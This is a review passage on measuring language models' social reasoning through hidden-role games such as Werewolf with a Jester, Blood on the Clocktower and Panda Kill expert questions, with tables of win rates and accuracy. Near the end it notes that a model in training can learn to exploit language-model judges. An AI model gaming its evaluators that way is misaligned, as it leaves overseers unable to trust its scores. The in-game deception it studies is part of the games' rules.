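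Organisers can control for most of these by swapping sides, counting illegal moves and mixing models in the same game. They will find it harder to rule out that a model is repeating published strategy, because people have written about Werewolf online since the 1990s. But reading advice may not help much. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, prompting and similar methods raised Qwen3-4B's win rate by only about six percentage points, far less than training did. Qwen3-4B is small, however, and a larger model might make better use of advice.

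### A player who wants to be voted out

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) describes another shortcut, which is to always vote for the most suspicious player. If wolves tend to look guilty, a villager who does this makes the same choices as one who thinks carefully about everybody's motives, so win rates can't be used to distinguish the two.

Mittal separated them by adding a Jester, a role from human versions of Mafia. The Jester wins only if the others vote the Jester out, which ends the game and means everyone else loses. The other nine players are six villagers, a Doctor and two wolves. There is no Seer, because a Seer's checks would give the village reliable evidence. Players vote once, hear the accused defend themselves, and vote again.

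A villager cannot easily tell whether a suspicious player is a wolf or the Jester. A wolf knows its partner, so anyone else who looks guilty must be the Jester or a villager. Voting out a villager brings the wolves closer to parity, but voting out the Jester makes them lose immediately. A wolf in doubt can vote for somebody else and kill the suspicious player at night, when killing the Jester would only waste the wolves' kill.

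One model played every role in each game. Mittal ran ten games with each model, and ten more in which the Jester could read lessons the model had written after earlier games. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated with the same kind of recursion as for the eight-player game. It assumes that the players vote out someone at random every day, the wolves kill a random opponent every night and the Doctor never saves anyone.

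| | Jester wins | Village wins | Wolves win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, with lessons | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with lessons | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with lessons | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| All 60 games | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Daily lottery | 23% | 19% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, the Jester won 60–70% of games, but the win rate was in that range for all three models only when the Jester had lessons to read.

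At least one of GPT-4.1's wolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, compared with 20–30% for DeepSeek and 30–40% for Llama. If two wolves each voted at random for anyone but themselves and their partner, at least one would vote for the Jester in about 27% of games, so only GPT-4.1's wolves were clearly worse than chance. Their prompt had warned them of this danger, telling them not to vote for someone acting "too suspicious".

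Mittal then replaced the Jester with another villager. GPT-4.1's village won all 11 of these games, and 35% of similar games that included the Jester. Mittal concludes that the villagers had been following a cue that the Jester used against them.

The 11 straight wins are good evidence that a perfect record can reveal little about social reasoning. A ten-player village with two wolves and no special roles would win 30% of games by voting players out at random, and discussion could not improve on that if the wolves lied perfectly. The Doctor might raise the figure somewhat, but a village that wins every time is almost certainly facing wolves who give themselves away.

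The Jester's wins are harder to interpret. Across the 60 games, the village won about twice as often as it would have by lottery, and the wolves won far less often than they would have. The Jester's win rate also depends on how well the Jester plays. DeepSeek's win rate as the Jester rose from 30% to 70% after it read its lessons, although the other players' instructions had not changed.

Several things other than poor reasoning could explain the wolves' votes:

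- **Habit.** In the main games, the same name always belonged to the Jester. Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with the roles shuffled, and its wolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 93% of the games with lessons. The names were therefore not the cause.
- **Cover.** Votes are public, so a wolf who expects the village to remove an innocent player has a reason to join in. This makes sense only if the wolf thinks the suspect is probably not the Jester.
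- **A lack of evidence.** DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished transcripts and labelled the Jester correctly 25% of the time. Mittal calls this chance, because there are four roles. But there is only one Jester among ten players, and a judge who handed out labels in those proportions would be right about 10% of the time. The transcripts may therefore contain some signs of who the Jester is.

Mittal also counts night kills of the Jester as self-sabotage by the wolves, which brings the total for GPT-4.1 to 19 of 20 games. Six of those 19 were night kills, which the wolves' prompt allowed and which prevent a Jester win. The Jester had not spoken in any of the games it lost with GPT-4.1, so most of these kills probably came before the first discussion and are not evidence of how the wolves read people.

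The strongest evidence for Mittal's conclusion comes from the rerun with shuffled roles. When GPT-4.1's Jester had lessons to read, it won 28 of 30 games and the village won one. The Jester's acting can't influence a random vote, so these players would have done much better voting at random than trusting their suspicions.

All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have managed more complicated plans. One of the Blood on the Clocktower games that Patel published includes a role similar to the Jester called the Saint, a good player whose execution immediately wins the game for evil. Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6, and the good players had correctly cornered the Demon. One evil player had a secret power to become the Demon if the current one died. She joined in accusing him and proposed that, if the game continued after his execution, the village should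 execute the player claiming to be the Saint the next day, and the Saint agreed.

Her plan relied on the good players not knowing about her power. When the game continued after the execution, they would mistakenly conclude that they had executed the wrong person. A player who only followed suspicion could not have planned this. But Patel chose the game as an impressive example, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 reasons this well.

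### Comparing models with expert players

Song and colleagues avoided win rates by comparing models with skilled people. They collected more than 80 games from the television programme *Panda Kill*, with over 100 hours of video, 48 players and 15 sets of rules. Annotators matched each speech to its speaker and reconstructed the votes and night actions. (The paper also reports 32.4 million tokens of speech. That would be about 90 tokens per second, so the figure is probably far too high.)

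The annotators then marked decisive moments involving the most valuable player on the winning side. For each moment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question from that player's point of view. The correct answer describes what the player did. Gemini also wrote eight wrong answers, some based on hypothetical cases in which a player had a different role or a clue was missing. People checked the wrong answers.

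One question casts the model as a wolf posing as the Guard. The correct answer is to point out the two remaining villagers with special powers and hint that a fellow wolf should end the day by revealing himself. This works because a rule lets the model's wolf kill twice a night once the other wolves are gone.

The questions cover five skills. In two further tests, the model has to vote and to name the opposing players. The vote counts as correct if it matches the expert's, even if the expert was voting to mislead. The table shows six of the 15 models.

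| Model | Questions about speech and strategy | Same vote as the expert | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.8% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

Eight of the 15 models scored below 50% on the questions. Guessing among nine answers would give 11%, and even GPT-5-nano scored nearly three times that, although Song and colleagues describe the smallest models as close to random.

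The models were best at choosing a persuasive statement (62% on average) and choosing a strategy (59%). They did worse on questions about deception (46%), weighing alternative actions (45%) and inferring players' roles (44%).

Not knowing the rules explains little of this. When the researchers put a short summary of the rules before each question, GPT-5-nano's score rose from 31.7% to 33.5% and GPT-5's from 60.3% to 60.9%. They also replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries to test whether persuasive language was misleading the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on the voting and identification tests rose from 49.6% to 52.9%, but its score on the questions fell from 57.6% to 54.9%. Persuasive language may have misled it a little when it voted, but the wording of the speeches also contained useful information.

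Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten-point lead on the questions is suspect because Gemini wrote them. It came fifth at identifying opponents, where the answers come from the game's record, and GPT-5 came first.

Song and colleagues reject winning as a measure of individual skill, yet they take their correct answers from expert players on the winning side. A winning player's move is not necessarily the best one, and another expert might have chosen differently.

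The ranking also differs from results in actual play. GPT-5 finished well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Foaster's 2025 tournament, but Gemini did better on Song and colleagues' questions and votes. Gemini helped write the questions, which could explain its lead on them but not on the votes. Playing like a television expert may not be what beats other language models. Both sets of results are about a year old, and neither includes the leading models of late 2026.

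### Testing one skill at a time

Researchers can also test theory of mind without such games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the false-belief test, one of the most widely used in research on people. Someone puts an object away and leaves, another person moves it, and a child has to say where the first person will look for it. Language models can answer the same question.

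These tests have a version of the published-strategy problem. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) warns that models may have seen similar puzzles during training. A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, uses a stricter measure, counting a scenario only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, met this standard in 12.3% of scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 do far better but are still less consistent than people.

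Rocca and colleagues built a two-player conversation game in which the players know different things and have to coordinate. Only the most advanced models managed this. Most failures came from losing track of who knew what, for example by treating something only one player knew as common knowledge. In Avalon, a Merlin who talked as if everyone knew which players were evil would be making the same mistake.

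Tests of theory of mind give mixed results, and a model's apparent ability depends heavily on the task. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* adapted two classic psychology experiments to a word game and found that the reasoning models of its time did significantly worse on them than older models.

A skill measured by a separate test may also be only loosely related to winning. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games in which three players share a secret word and a fourth has a related one. Models that were better at spotting the odd player out tended to win more (correlation 0.61), but with only nine models this could be chance (p = 0.17). A player's influence was more closely related to their position in the network of votes (correlation about 0.87).

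Other researchers measure separate skills within full games. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, scored how well models playing Secret Hitler identified roles, kept up a deception and changed the state of the game. Compared with rule-based programs and human games, the models were better at conversation than at planning. *InMind* (2025) annotated 30 human games of Avalon with the players' reasoning as it developed, and found that models had trouble reasoning over time and adapting their strategy. Mirakhor calculates eight measures of theory of mind from the beliefs agents report during Among Us meetings.

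### The case for full games

The main argument for scoring full games is that they combine inference, speech and coordination, as real social situations do. A model could pass a separate test of each and still fail to apply the information it was tested on at the right moment. Wolves played by GPT-4.1 had a written warning about the Jester and voted for the Jester anyway, which a quiz on the rules would not have revealed. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from other benchmarks that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly. A single-player question test can't measure coordination.

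Players can use all three skills in these games, but they don't have to. DeepRole won without speaking, GRAIL could win without reading the chat, and crews in the Minecraft version of Among Us rarely needed the vote. A high win rate shows that a system has some effective combination of skills. Researchers have to remove the skills one at a time to find out which combination it is.

Full games also become harder as the opponents improve. A fixed set of questions stops being useful once the best models answer nearly all of them, but tournament organisers can always bring in a stronger opponent. In Patel's test, GPT-6 Astra was still far ahead of a leading model released seven months earlier. However, a win against a weak opponent is less impressive. GPT-4.1's village won all 11 games because it was playing against GPT-4.1's wolves.

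Finally, a win can be determined without a judge. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* gives this as a reason to train on games, because language models used as judges are expensive and inconsistent, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Mittal's study shows how unreliable such judgements can be. A pattern-matching program and two language models sorted the Jester's lessons by how deeply the lessons considered other players' beliefs. All three ranked DeepSeek's lessons highest, but the language models agreed with the program on individual lessons no more often than expected by chance.

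The result of a game avoids this problem but doesn't show why a side won. It is most informative when it depends on a single inference, such as the Assassin's guess in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. Even then, Merlin's carelessness may contribute as much to a correct guess as the Assassin's perceptiveness.
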